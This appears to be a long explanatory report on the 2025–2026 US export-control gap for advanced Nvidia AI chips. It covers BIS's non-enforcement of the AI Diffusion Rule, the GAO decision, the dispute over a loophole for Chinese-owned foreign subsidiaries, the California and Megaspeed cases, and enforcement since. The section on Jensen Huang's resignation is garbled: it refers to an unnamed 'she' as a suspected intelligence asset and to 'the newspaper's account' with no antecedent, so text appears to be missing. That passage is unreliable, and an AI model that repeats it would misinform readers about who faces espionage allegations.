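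Commerce also argued that it was only explaining how it would use its enforcement discretion. It compared the policy with earlier government decisions that GAO had not treated as reviewable rules, including a Justice Department instruction to prosecute everyone who entered the country illegally. GAO found that the Justice Department had changed how strictly it enforced the immigration laws but not people's obligations under them, whereas BIS had set aside a whole regulation, so that in practice companies no longer had to meet its requirements.

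GAO thought the case was closer to a decision by the National Credit Union Administration, a financial regulator, to stop requiring certain credit unions to report their income from overdraft fees. GAO had treated that decision as a rule because it changed what the credit unions had to do. It also countered Commerce with the department's own statement that not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties."

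### What the decision changed in law

In GAO's view, BIS had skipped a required step, and the non-enforcement policy could not take effect without that step. But GAO is an office of Congress and cannot order BIS to enforce a regulation. Its decision did not cancel the policy or create a license requirement.

This weakened exporters' legal basis for relying on the press release. The law firm Pillsbury concludes that the AI Diffusion Rule remained in effect and that BIS had taken no legally valid action to excuse companies from complying. On that view, the worldwide requirement applied even to a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent, although BIS did not intend to enforce it against such sales. Pillsbury notes that the government has five years to bring a case over an export violation, but that companies could argue they relied on what BIS told them.

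GAO confirmed that BIS had not sent the press release to Congress, and Pillsbury found no indication of whether it would. If BIS did send it and Congress rejected the policy, BIS could not adopt another in substantially the same form. Rejection was unlikely, however, because it would require President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

GAO did not discuss the headquarters test. Baker McKenzie (2026), in a note for clients in Japan, says the procedural defect does not affect license requirements that existed before the AI Diffusion Rule. This is right about the defect, since BIS adopted the headquarters test in 2023 through a published regulation. But it does not settle whether the test still applied to ".a" items after its move into section 742.6.

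The GAO decision shows how a careful outside reader understood the policy shortly before BIS clarified it. GAO called it a "blanket" policy and cited section 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A) for one of the requirements that BIS had suspended. It mentioned no exception for Chinese-owned buyers. This lends some support to companies that say they were confused, though GAO was not asked about Chinese-owned buyers and had no need to look for an exception.

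BIS set out the exception 19 days later in the May 31 guidance, without mentioning GAO, and kept applying its non-enforcement policy to other buyers. When the Malaysian subsidiary places its order in June 2026, the server maker needs a license under section 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A). The text of the regulation had required this license throughout the gap period.

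## Was it legal to sell the chips without a license?

It was not legal, according to an unnamed BIS official quoted in Mackenzie Hawkins's Bloomberg article of 5 June 2026, *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips*. The official said that the loophole had never existed and that any company that shipped the chips to Chinese firms without a license before the May 31 guidance had violated US export controls.

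Others in the Trump administration disagreed. Hawkins reported that officials had spent a week arguing over what their China technology policy had been for the past year. At least some believed that BIS's May 2025 decisions had made sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries legal until BIS posted the guidance. Some export-control practitioners privately said the same. Hawkins described it as unclear whether companies had made such sales, and officials were looking into it.

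Shipments into China were not in dispute. Companies widely understood that BIS would keep enforcing the chip controls that had applied since 2023 to 45 countries, including China and most of the Middle East. BIS had not said whether any customers in other countries still needed a license.

### The "floodgates" paper

"The floodgates have quietly opened", an anonymous paper dated 29 May 2026, argued that the sales were legal. According to Hawkins's sources, people outside the administration wrote it. The paper spread quickly through the government and alarmed people in the White House and Congress.

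The paper described two loopholes, one for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries and one for chips that foundries make to order. It argued that the first existed because BIS had stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule and no other general provision required a license to sell the most powerful chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a country like Malaysia.

The unnamed writers exaggerated when they concluded that, because of the two loopholes, US rules no longer stopped Chinese companies from getting the most advanced AI chips. BIS still controlled shipments to China itself, though a Chinese company could have avoided much of the effect of those controls by using data centers abroad.

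The paper also claimed that in spring 2026 BIS had given a company a "written advisory opinion", a formal answer to a question about the rules, confirming that the company needed no license to ship advanced AI chips to Chinese customers in most countries. The paper offered no evidence, and the BIS official told Hawkins that the claim was false. When Hawkins asked whether BIS had confirmed the loophole in any other written communication, the official said the agency was reviewing its records, so the denial did not rule out a less formal letter or an email.

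Such a document would show that BIS had once accepted the argument it now rejects, and the company that received it would have a strong defense. In a letter to Under Secretary Kessler dated 17 July (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), Senator Warren requested every advisory opinion or other written communication to a company since May 2025 about whether it needed a license to ship advanced AI chips to Chinese-headquartered companies or their subsidiaries. She set a deadline of 7 August and cited a 2018 law that entitles her, as the committee's senior Democrat, to such information. No such document appears to have become public.

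### Why the answer depends on the seller

Nvidia says the loophole could not have applied to its own sales. A company official told Freifeld and Potkin that the Commerce Department had sent Nvidia a letter imposing a license requirement, so it could not ship the chips regardless of the loophole. The official's description fits an "is-informed" letter, which BIS can use to impose a license requirement on a single company. Neither Reuters nor Bloomberg gave the letter's date or wording. Hawkins reported that Nvidia and its competitor AMD face their own controls on sales to Chinese customers anywhere in the world.

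But data centers typically buy Nvidia's chips inside servers that other companies assemble. A letter to Nvidia does not bind a server maker in Taiwan that has already bought the chips. An Nvidia official told Hawkins that the company knew of the argument that no license was required, but that this argument did not apply to Nvidia's direct shipments. The dispute is therefore mainly about server makers.

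Nvidia's statement that the guidance changed nothing for the company can therefore be true whatever the server makers did. Its spokesperson also defended the server makers, saying that Nvidia's partners had consistently acted as though the loophole did not exist. The spokesperson called the loophole a "social media story" and "not a live issue for our ecosystem". Nvidia has a commercial interest in saying this, and it may not know about every resale.

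Some independent evidence supports Nvidia's account. According to Hawkins, some firms kept applying for licenses during the gap period, for example to ship advanced Nvidia chips to the Chinese technology company Alibaba in Malaysia. These firms either thought they needed a license or did not want to risk selling without one. Their applications are weak evidence of what less cautious sellers did, but they would make it harder for a seller to argue that the whole industry thought the requirement had lapsed.

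### How well each position fits the regulation

The text of the EAR favors BIS. An agency can decline to enforce a regulation but cannot repeal it by press release, and the worldwide license requirement remained in the EAR throughout the gap period.

But BIS chose not to enforce that requirement against sales to companies with no Chinese parent. Its position therefore depends on an exception to the non-enforcement policy that was not in the May 2025 press release. Lawyers did not report one at the time either. *BIS Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (Snyder, 2025) says only that BIS officials would not enforce the rule.

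BIS can reply that everyone had to assume some unwritten exception. The worldwide requirement in section 742.6 also covered China, and Hawkins describes the AI Diffusion Rule as the only existing regulation that broadly restricted AI chip exports. If BIS had stopped enforcing all of it, server makers could have sent Blackwell servers to most customers in Shanghai. No one in the dispute thought BIS had meant this. Companies assumed that the older controls on China and other listed countries still applied, but the headquarters test was an older control too. The press release gives no reason why the country controls would survive without the headquarters test.

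The five-paragraph guidance of 31 May 2026 did not amend the EAR, so it could not have created a license requirement that did not exist the day before. This is a problem for the opposing position, which implies that the law changed that day.

The argument makes more sense as a claim about enforcement. On this version, a license was required, but BIS had waived the requirement for all buyers outside the 45 countries and withdrew the waiver for Chinese companies' subsidiaries on 31 May. Sellers would then have broken a rule that BIS had told them it would not enforce. This doesn't show that the sales were legal, but it gives the sellers a serious objection to being punished.

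Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) raises the idea of a return to the 2023 headquarters test. This idea avoids some of these problems and is probably close to what BIS intended in May 2025. But the press release did not put ".a" items back into the section that contained the test, and the guidance relies on section 742.6 instead.

The sales therefore most likely did require a license. Whether the government could punish a company for selling without one is a harder question.

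### What each position means for past sales

The table compares BIS's position with the view that BIS had waived the license requirement. Its entries apply to sales made without a license during the gap period, unless the table gives another date.

| Sale | If BIS is right | If BIS had waived the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia sells directly to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia | Violation | Violation, because of the Commerce letter |
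| Server maker sells to the subsidiary and knows about its parent | Violation | Not punishable |
| Server maker sells to the subsidiary, which has hidden its parent | Violation if liability is strict | Not punishable |
| Server maker ships to a data center in Shanghai | Violation | Violation |
| Server maker sells to the subsidiary in June 2026 | Violation | Violation |

Even if BIS is right, a violation would not necessarily lead to a criminal conviction, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires prosecutors to show that the defendant acted willfully. A server maker that read the press release, took legal advice and sold openly to Alibaba's Malaysian subsidiary would have a good defense. A company that forged the buyer's papers would struggle to claim it believed the sale was legal, because it would then have had little reason to hide it.

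BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that a violation was willful. Hogan Lovells warns that BIS could bring such cases on a strict liability basis "moving forward". For past sales, a company could argue that BIS had not given it fair notice of the requirement, a defense that American courts recognize. The argument would be weaker for a sale made after January 2026, when BIS confirmed in its rule on H200 sales that it would presumptively deny licenses for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

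Lawyers' advice reflects this uncertainty. Greenberg Traurig tells companies to reassess their recent transactions if they treated the non-enforcement policy as a broader relaxation of the rules. Rosenbaum and Levitt write that exporters should not treat the policy as a "blanket safe harbor".

The answer also affects whether data centers can keep using the chips. If the sales were violations, General Prohibition Ten requires data centers that know about them to have BIS's permission to keep using the servers. If the sales were lawful, the data centers never needed that permission, and BIS could not cite an illegal sale as a reason for withdrawing it.

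Orders that companies had signed but not shipped by 31 May are a simpler case. The seller needed a license for anything it shipped after that date, because the requirement applies to the shipment rather than the contract. Asia Times quoted a pseudonymous Chinese writer, "Ling Gen", who complained that the guidance left these contracts in limbo because BIS had provided no transition period. The guidance also applies to Nvidia's H200, which is well above the ".a" threshold, though Ling Gen thought the chip was not covered and suggested that data centers might switch to it.

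### Reactions in Washington and Beijing

Most of the politicians and experts who commented publicly, including some who supported BIS's action, assumed that there had been a loophole, although BIS said there had never been one. In *Moolenaar: Trump Administration Right to Close Loophole* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, praised BIS for closing the loophole. He argued that a Chinese company is subject to the Communist Party's national security laws wherever it operates, and should not get chips that its parent cannot legally buy.

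By August he had changed his wording. In a letter to Kessler that the House Select Committee on China (2026) released, he thanked Kessler for recent actions "to clarify guidance" on the license requirement. He also asked for similar guidance on foundries, warning that chipmakers might otherwise cite the ambiguity about their obligations as a defense against enforcement. Server makers that sold chips before BIS clarified the headquarters test could make the same argument.

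In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren and Kim Statement on Trump Administration Failure*, Warren and Andy Kim, a Democratic senator from New Jersey, said the administration's failure to update the rules "may have inadvertently allowed" the most advanced chips to flow to companies headquartered in China. They called on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify and urged his department to close the loophole with "clear and comprehensive guidance", so they evidently did not think the guidance BIS had just posted was enough.

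McGuire took the clearest position on legality. In a 1 June post quoted by Asia Times, he wrote that BIS had potentially allowed Chinese companies to buy Blackwell chips "all legally and without a license". In his view, BIS caused the problem by saying it would stop enforcing certain regulations without specifying which ones. David Feith, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council, was more tentative. In his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), he said that dropping the AI Diffusion Rule "appears to have created a gap".

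Saif Khan, who worked on chip rules in the Biden administration, told Hawkins that BIS had arguably nullified its rule on foundries' customer checks without rescinding it, because the rule depended on the worldwide license requirement that BIS was no longer enforcing.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national security research institute in Washington, took both legal positions in *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026). The paper describes a loophole that arose when the Commerce Department stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. It also says the guidance suggests that American firms had sold the chips "illicitly", and it calls on the department to begin revoking Chinese firms' access to "unlawfully procured" chips. If the loophole made the sales legal, the chips were not unlawfully procured. FDD's proposal that Congress investigate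 the scale of the sales would make sense under either position.

China's Ministry of Commerce did not say whether past purchases were legal. Asked about the loophole on 4 June, its spokeswoman He Yongqian objected to US export controls in general. In CCTV's *China-US Export Control/Semiconductor* (2026), she accuses the United States of using national security as a pretext and urges it to end its "discriminatory measures against China". Another pseudonymous columnist in the Asia Times article, "Little Chunping", defended the purchases, saying that Chinese subsidiaries had bought Blackwell chips "in full compliance", but gave no details of any purchase.

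These views partly reflect the interests of the people who hold them. BIS would have to admit a serious lapse if it agreed that the sales were legal, and the administration's critics have a stronger case if the sales were legal. None of the public statements cites a contract, a BIS letter or a court ruling that would settle the matter.

### Enforcement since June 2026

Neither BIS nor the Justice Department appears to have announced a case against a company for selling chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary during the gap period. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July, Kessler (2026) listed the bureau's most important recent cases. They included a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials over chipmaking equipment, a $95 million penalty on Cadence over chip design software, and the indictment of three people accused of diverting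 servers through Southeast Asia. He did not mention any investigation into gap-period sales.

Later cases have also concerned chips going into China. On 1 October federal agents arrested the owner of a California technology company, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). Prosecutors accuse the owner of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes five prosecutions, with 14 defendants, over alleged attempts to move equipment into China. Prosecutors in such cases do not have to show that the headquarters test was in force, because shipments to China needed a license under either position.

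The lack of a case is weak evidence that no violations occurred. Kessler told the committee that his enforcement officials had "more cases and leads than they can handle" and asked for money to expand their unit from 299 positions to 669. Export investigations can also take years. Prosecutors may prefer a smuggling case with forged documents to one in which defendants can cite a BIS press release in their defense.

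The government may also have received self-disclosures that it has not made public, but a company that thinks its sales were lawful has little reason to file one. Filing could prompt an investigation into sales that BIS may not know about. BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), but the rescission did not settle whether companies can face penalties for earlier sales.

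## Did Chinese-owned companies outside China get the chips?

Yes, though the clearest cases are in California, where the gap made no difference because the companies could buy the chips inside the United States without anyone needing an export license. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips*, a November 2026 investigation, identified two American companies with Chinese owners among Nvidia's customers. The evidence is thinner for Malaysia, Singapore and the other countries where the headquarters test came into doubt. It consists mainly of one unnamed person's estimate, a former official's judgment, and trade records in which the final owner is hard to identify.

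### Buying chips, moving them and using them

"Reached China" can mean that a Chinese-owned company abroad bought the chips, that someone moved them into China, or that people in China used them over a network. The table shows which of these meanings fit each of four hypothetical cases.

| Case | Does a Chinese-owned company abroad own the chips? | Are the chips in China? | Do people in China use them? |
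|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary buys servers, and engineers in Beijing train models on them | Yes | No | Yes |
| The same subsidiary uses its servers only for a shopping site in Malaysia | Yes | No | No |
| A Malaysian company with no Chinese parent buys servers and rents them to a start-up in Shanghai | No | No | Yes |
| A Singapore trader with no Chinese parent buys servers and smuggles them to Shenzhen | No | Yes | Yes |

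The gap mattered only for purchases by companies with a Chinese parent, so it could have helped the Malaysian subsidiary. It could not have helped the start-up, because the headquarters test did not stop the start-up from renting computing power. It could not have helped the smuggler either, because nobody disputed that a shipment to Shenzhen needed a license.

Proving that a company used the gap would require evidence that the buyer's ultimate parent was in China, that the servers shipped between 13 May 2025 and 31 May 2026, and that the seller had no license. None of the cases below has evidence of all three.

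### Estimates for the gap period

On the day of the guidance, Freifeld and Potkin reported that a chip industry source "with deep supply-chain knowledge" estimated that companies had exported hundreds of thousands of chips through the loophole. The estimate covers purchases by Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries and does not imply that the chips went on to China.

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the general limit for a country like Malaysia was equivalent to about 22,000 B200s over three years. If "hundreds of thousands" means at least 200,000 chips, and those chips were B200s, Chinese subsidiaries in all countries together obtained about nine times that limit in roughly one year.

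Someone who works in the supply chain could plausibly notice orders of that size. But Nvidia should have noticed them too, and its spokesperson said its partners had always behaved as though the loophole did not exist. The Reuters report gives no method for the estimate and names no sellers or buyers. It is unclear whether the source counted only companies with a Chinese parent or also local companies that bought chips to rent to Chinese customers. These groups are easy to confuse, but only the companies with a Chinese parent needed the loophole.

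McGuire's statement that Chinese companies had been buying the chips "very likely at scale" supports the same conclusion, but he gave no number and relied partly on the guidance itself. He also considered such purchases legal, a view that appears in The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says*, but their legality doesn't show how many companies made them.

Five days after the guidance, Hawkins wrote that it was unclear whether any such sales had occurred. That uncertainty is limited evidence against the sales, because BIS normally learns about a planned sale from the license application. A server maker that thought it needed no license would not have applied for one, so BIS would have had to ask companies for their sales records. The officials who were still checking in June 2026 may not have had the information.

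The license applications that Hawkins did find, for shipments to Alibaba in Malaysia, show that a large Chinese company wanted advanced Nvidia chips outside China and that at least some sellers were willing to supply them if BIS agreed. The applications do not show how many chips Alibaba received, and a licensed purchase would not have depended on the gap.

Some unlicensed sales probably took place. Chinese companies wanted the chips, some officials and export-control practitioners thought the sales were legal, and the legal uncertainty lasted more than a year. The size of the trade is much less certain, because nobody outside Reuters can check how its source arrived at the estimate.

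The New York Times' October 2025 investigation, *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, cites experts who think that smugglers have moved "perhaps hundreds of thousands" of restricted chips into China. That number is similar to the Reuters estimate but doesn't confirm it, because the smuggled chips are in China and the subsidiaries' chips may not be. The same article describes vast data centers that Chinese companies have built in Southeast Asia as a "legal gray area". Those data centers are closer to the subject of the May 31 guidance, and the article shows that reporters knew about the practice well before BIS clarified the rule.

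### Why trade figures do not show who owns the chips

An increase in server orders from Southeast Asia could reflect large purchases by Chinese subsidiaries or a general boom in data centers. National trade statistics cannot distinguish between the two because they total the value of goods by type, origin and destination, without recording who ultimately owns the importer.

The statistics would show a single total for three identical shipments of B200 servers that arrived in Malaysia in the same week, even if one belonged to an American cloud company, one to a Malaysian company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, and one to a Chinese company's subsidiary.

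The customer's address can also differ from the place of delivery. A company in Singapore may pay for servers that the seller ships directly to Malaysia, so the seller's revenue from Singapore may not match Singapore's import figures. A company that hosts servers for other businesses may be listed as their importer without owning them. A smuggler who sends servers on to China is unlikely to declare them accurately.

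A buyer's registration in Singapore does not reliably show its nationality. Many Chinese firms have opened offices there to reduce their risks from US-China tension, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). This practice is nicknamed "Singapore-washing".

Trade records for individual companies are more informative because they can identify the exporter and sometimes the recipient. According to Asia Times, The New York Times used such records to find that Aivres, a California server maker, shipped at least $5.6 billion worth of advanced technology to Southeast Asia from April 2024 to February 2026. Computers with Blackwell chips made up more than $3 billion of this. Asia Times reports that Chinese customers ultimately used the servers.

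Servers owned by non-Chinese companies could also serve Chinese customers. The Wall Street Journal traced one batch of about 2,300 Blackwell chips, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, and a company in Jakarta ended up operating them in 32 server racks. The user was INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health care. Indonesian import statistics would record these racks only as imported computers.

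This is good evidence that people in China used Blackwell chips, but the chips stayed in Indonesia and INF Tech did not own them. Export lawyers told the Journal that the arrangement complied with US rules, according to PC Gamer. The headquarters test did not apply because the buyer in Jakarta was not a Chinese company's subsidiary.

If BIS had enforced the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement, the Indonesian buyer would have needed a license or an exception. A former Commerce Department official told the Journal that the rule would have let the government examine the customers buying chips as well as the exporter. The May 31 guidance would not have changed this case.

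### The two California companies

CBS News published its investigation on 25 November 2026. Faisal (2026) writes in *CBS Investigation* that the reporters used dozens of corporate filings and court records and examined Nvidia's business relationships since 2023. These sources are useful for establishing who owns a company, but less so for finding out where its servers are or who logs in to them.

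One of the two companies is RiCloud AI, a data-center firm in San Jose. Its parent, Yuxing InfoTech Investment Holdings, is based in Shenzhen and listed in Hong Kong. RiCloud became an Nvidia partner in December 2025, about ten weeks after its incorporation. It later became a "preferred" cloud partner, a status that brings technical support and priority access to Nvidia's most advanced chips.

CBS also found that Yuxing's chief executive and co-owner, Cong Yu, has a degree in national defense mobilization from a university run by the Chinese military. The degree is a reason to look more closely at the company, but not evidence that the military uses RiCloud's chips.

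RiCloud's ultimate parent company, Yuxing, is in Country Group D:5, so RiCloud meets the description in the headquarters test. But Nvidia needs no license to deliver a server to RiCloud in California, because the delivery is not an export. This was true before, during and after the gap period.

In its public filings, Nvidia counts its sales to RiCloud as sales within the United States. Its recorded sales to China, which Faisal puts at nearly $20 billion last year, therefore exclude at least one buyer with a parent company in Shenzhen.

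The export rules matter if the servers leave the United States. ChinaTechNews' *based firms with Chinese owners buying advanced Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) reports that some of the chips that Chinese-owned companies bought in the United States were later leased or sold to other companies in Southeast Asia. Those exports could have depended on the gap only if the recipients were subsidiaries of Chinese companies and the servers shipped during the gap period.

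CBS also examined Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese company that used to import whisky. In 2026, RiCloud agreed to lease it 300 servers with Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, in a deal worth $120 million. If these are standard eight-chip servers, the deal covers about 2,400 chips, at $50,000 per chip. A careful seller would ask such a customer who will actually use the servers, though the company may have changed its business simply because computing power is in demand.

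The other company in the investigation is Aivres, which exported the $5.6 billion in technology. Nvidia ranks it as an "elite" partner, the highest tier. Aivres used to be called Inspur, which is also the name of a Chinese company that the US government put on the Entity List in March 2023. Faisal describes the Chinese company as Aivres's parent, while Tom's Hardware mentions claims that it owns part of Aivres, so the size of its stake is uncertain.

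Aivres itself is not on the Entity List, and BIS suspended its rule on listed companies' affiliates in November 2025. This weakness is separate from the gap, and Aivres would have benefited from it even if BIS had never written the AI Diffusion Rule.

Aivres's business also shows a limit of the headquarters test, which applies to the buyer and not the seller. Nvidia can sell chips to Aivres, which is Chinese-owned, because the sale takes place in California. Aivres can then sell them to an independent company in Indonesia because that company has no Chinese parent.

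The Aivres figures allow a rough check of the Reuters estimate. If its Blackwell computers cost about as much per chip as RiCloud's lease, $3 billion would buy about 60,000 chips. A lease price is only a crude guide to a sale price, so the real number could be much higher or lower. Even so, for the total to reach hundreds of thousands of chips, several exporters as large as Aivres would have to sell mainly to companies with Chinese parents. That is not impossible, since other large server makers also supply Southeast Asia, but the estimate looks high unless the source was also counting chips that local companies rent to Chinese users.

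The US government has not accused RiCloud or Aivres of wrongdoing, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips* (2026). CBS did not accuse Nvidia of wrongdoing. An analyst at C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that tracks sanctions violations, told CBS that the findings were a warning about accountability and enforcement.

### Who owned Megaspeed?

The headquarters test can be hard to apply when a company's ownership is unclear, as with Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud-computing company. Megaspeed grew out of 7Road, a Chinese video game company with state-backed investors. It began in 2015 as 7Road International, split from 7Road in 2023 and took its present name that March.

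On paper, Megaspeed now belongs to Swiftdata, a Singapore company set up in October 2023. A Reuters report on the companies' filings, carried by AsiaOne, found that both firms list the same two officers, both Singapore citizens. One of them, Tan Yong Peng, became a director of Swiftdata on 31 October 2023 and of Megaspeed less than two weeks later.

At about that time, according to media reports, the Chinese businesswoman Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang, stepped down as managing director after eight months. But she kept a role at Megaspeed, and US officials interviewed her as its chief executive in June 2025. Singapore's government said in November 2026 that she had been the company's chief executive, its chairwoman and one of its "key controllers". CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* (2026) calls her the controlling shareholder.

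Whether the headquarters test applied to Megaspeed depends on who owned it. If Singaporeans own Swiftdata, the test never applied. It probably also did not apply if Alice Huang owned the business personally, since she is not a parent company. But if 7Road or another company in China still controlled Megaspeed, every sale of advanced chips to it since November 2023 needed a license. The US government has been investigating the ownership structure for more than a year, according to ChinaTechNews' *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

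Megaspeed's purchases are better documented than its ownership. World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, which summarizes the New York Times investigation, says the company quickly bought $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips, mostly through Inspur's US subsidiary. This is consistent with Megaspeed's filings, which show its assets rising from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024. Its website offers customers access to Nvidia's H100 servers and to the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips.

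Megaspeed probably did not rely on the gap. Most of its growth came in 2024, when the headquarters test was clearly in force, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, within weeks of the press release that created the uncertainty. If Megaspeed had a Chinese parent, it got its chips by concealing that fact or because sellers did not check. If it did not, the sellers needed no license, and the important question is what happened to the chips afterward.

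### The Megaspeed investigations

US officials suspect that Megaspeed helped Chinese companies get around the export controls. The allegations include smuggling chips into China and giving customers there access to chips elsewhere. A company that offers cloud services from Malaysia could provide that access without shipping anything, and renting computing power to a Chinese company was largely legal at the time.

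The US Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026), dated 17 November, gives a chronology of the Megaspeed investigation. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean law enforcement. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The statement refers to criminal conduct that "may have occurred", but it does not announce charges or give a number of chips.

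Accounts of the handover to the Justice Department differ. According to the Taiwanese news report *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026), the New York Times reported on 9 November that the Commerce Department had halted its inquiry and passed it on after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators. The lawyer had told them that senior Commerce officials approved of the contact. Commerce officials replied that those senior officials had not told investigators to share information with Nvidia and had not interfered. The joint statement, released a week later, presents the handover as a normal step after the visit to Megaspeed.

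Singapore's police began their own investigation into "suspected breaches of our domestic laws" in October 2025, after a US senator asked the Commerce Department to find out whether Megaspeed had diverted Nvidia chips. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so its police had to look for offenses such as fraud and false declarations.

The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that the police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offenses over suspected false declarations in server purchases. They warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in Megaspeed, and Singapore has barred her from returning. The warning is an official finding about who ran Megaspeed and does not establish that the company sent chips to China. The police are still investigating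 Megaspeed and six other people.

Megaspeed denies breaking the law. In a statement on 12 November, it said that it had cooperated with US inspections and that an American law firm would carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Three days later, the company said that Alice Huang had left on 30 August 2025 and that its business was "legitimate and lawful".

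A careful census could test the smuggling allegation by comparing the serial numbers in Nvidia's sales records with those of the chips in Megaspeed's data centers. Any missing chips would need an explanation. But a full count would not show who had used the chips over a network. For that, investigators would need customer contracts and access logs. Megaspeed also hired the lawyers responsible for the census, so the Justice Department's findings will carry more weight if it publishes them.

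On 23 November, BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed, Swiftdata and five other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Sellers now need a license to supply them with anything subject to the EAR, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes BIS's reason, a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting advanced chips. BIS does not have to prove diversion to list a company, and the rule contains no finding that diversion happened.

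Because BIS listed the companies by name, a server maker no longer has to find out who owns Swiftdata to know that it needs a license. The rule also lists "7Road International" as another name for Megaspeed. This is Megaspeed's former name, so its inclusion is not evidence that 7Road still controls the company.

McGuire questioned whether the listing would work because BIS had left out a footnote that it often uses to make clear that restrictions on a listed company also cover foreign-made goods such as Nvidia's chips. But a BIS spokesperson said that exporting advanced chips to Megaspeed was now unlawful even if the chips came from outside the United States, and a Commerce official said the existing chip rules already gave BIS the necessary authority.

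Another company on the list, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore and has business ties to Megaspeed, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026). At least on BIS's reading of the headquarters test, sellers already needed a license to supply Apex with advanced AI chips, because its parent company is headquartered in China. The listing extends the requirement to all other goods subject to the EAR.

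Alibaba calls the listing "erroneous" and says it will "seek all legal avenues" to defend itself (Liang, 2026, *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*). It also says Apex "never diverted" restricted chips. Diversion means sending goods to a place or user that the rules do not allow, so a company can truthfully deny it and still own or rent advanced chips in Southeast Asia. BIS has not published evidence about what Apex bought.

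### Jensen Huang's resignation and return

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company spun off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023, bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia's chips, the New York Times reported in October 2025. US officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies get around export controls. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that the chips had been diverted.

Reuters could not verify the newspaper's account. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that she was probably an intelligence asset who shared information, not a trained spy, and that US agencies were still trying to determine the relationship. The Chinese government rejects the allegation. Nvidia's board opened an independent inquiry before the resignation, and the directors said they had no grounds to believe that anyone had compromised national security or Nvidia's secrets, according to EconoTimes'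 *Nvidia Board Opens Inquiry as Singapore Police Investigate Megaspeed* (2026).

The affair explains why Jensen Huang left, but it adds little to the evidence about chips. Megaspeed bought most of its servers through another company, and neither the government nor the board has said that Jensen Huang arranged the sales or knew of any diversion. The relationship gives investigators a reason to ask whether Nvidia examined Megaspeed as carefully as it would another customer. Nvidia's "no sell" decision in June 2025 counts somewhat in the company's favor, although it came a month after the Commerce Department asked for the sales records.

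Huang's absence lasted less than two weeks. Nvidia's chair had said that the board "does not intend" to bring him back, but the directors voted unanimously to reinstate him on 23 November, according to *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026). President Trump had publicly called for his return the day before. In a statement quoted in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026), Trump said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang and urged Nvidia to continue its internal investigation into whether it had complied with US export controls.

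ChinaTechNews reports that the Justice Department has been looking into Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, while Vice President JD Vance has said that Jensen Huang is not under investigation. Both can be true if prosecutors are interested in the relationship because of Alice Huang or Megaspeed and do not suspect Jensen Huang of a crime.

The scandal affected policy more than the May 31 guidance had in the preceding months. The Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 without putting it on the Entity List, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed Commerce Secretary Lutnick for this the day after the resignation. Trump defended Lutnick, saying he had been careful not to upset China. Republican Senator Pete Ricketts then proposed a bill that would have given the department 30 days to decide, but BIS listed the company before Congress could act.

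BIS had also released the November 2026 rule a week before the listing. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The Justice Department was still investigating Megaspeed when Jensen Huang returned to Nvidia.

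## By what other routes has China obtained restricted chips or their use?

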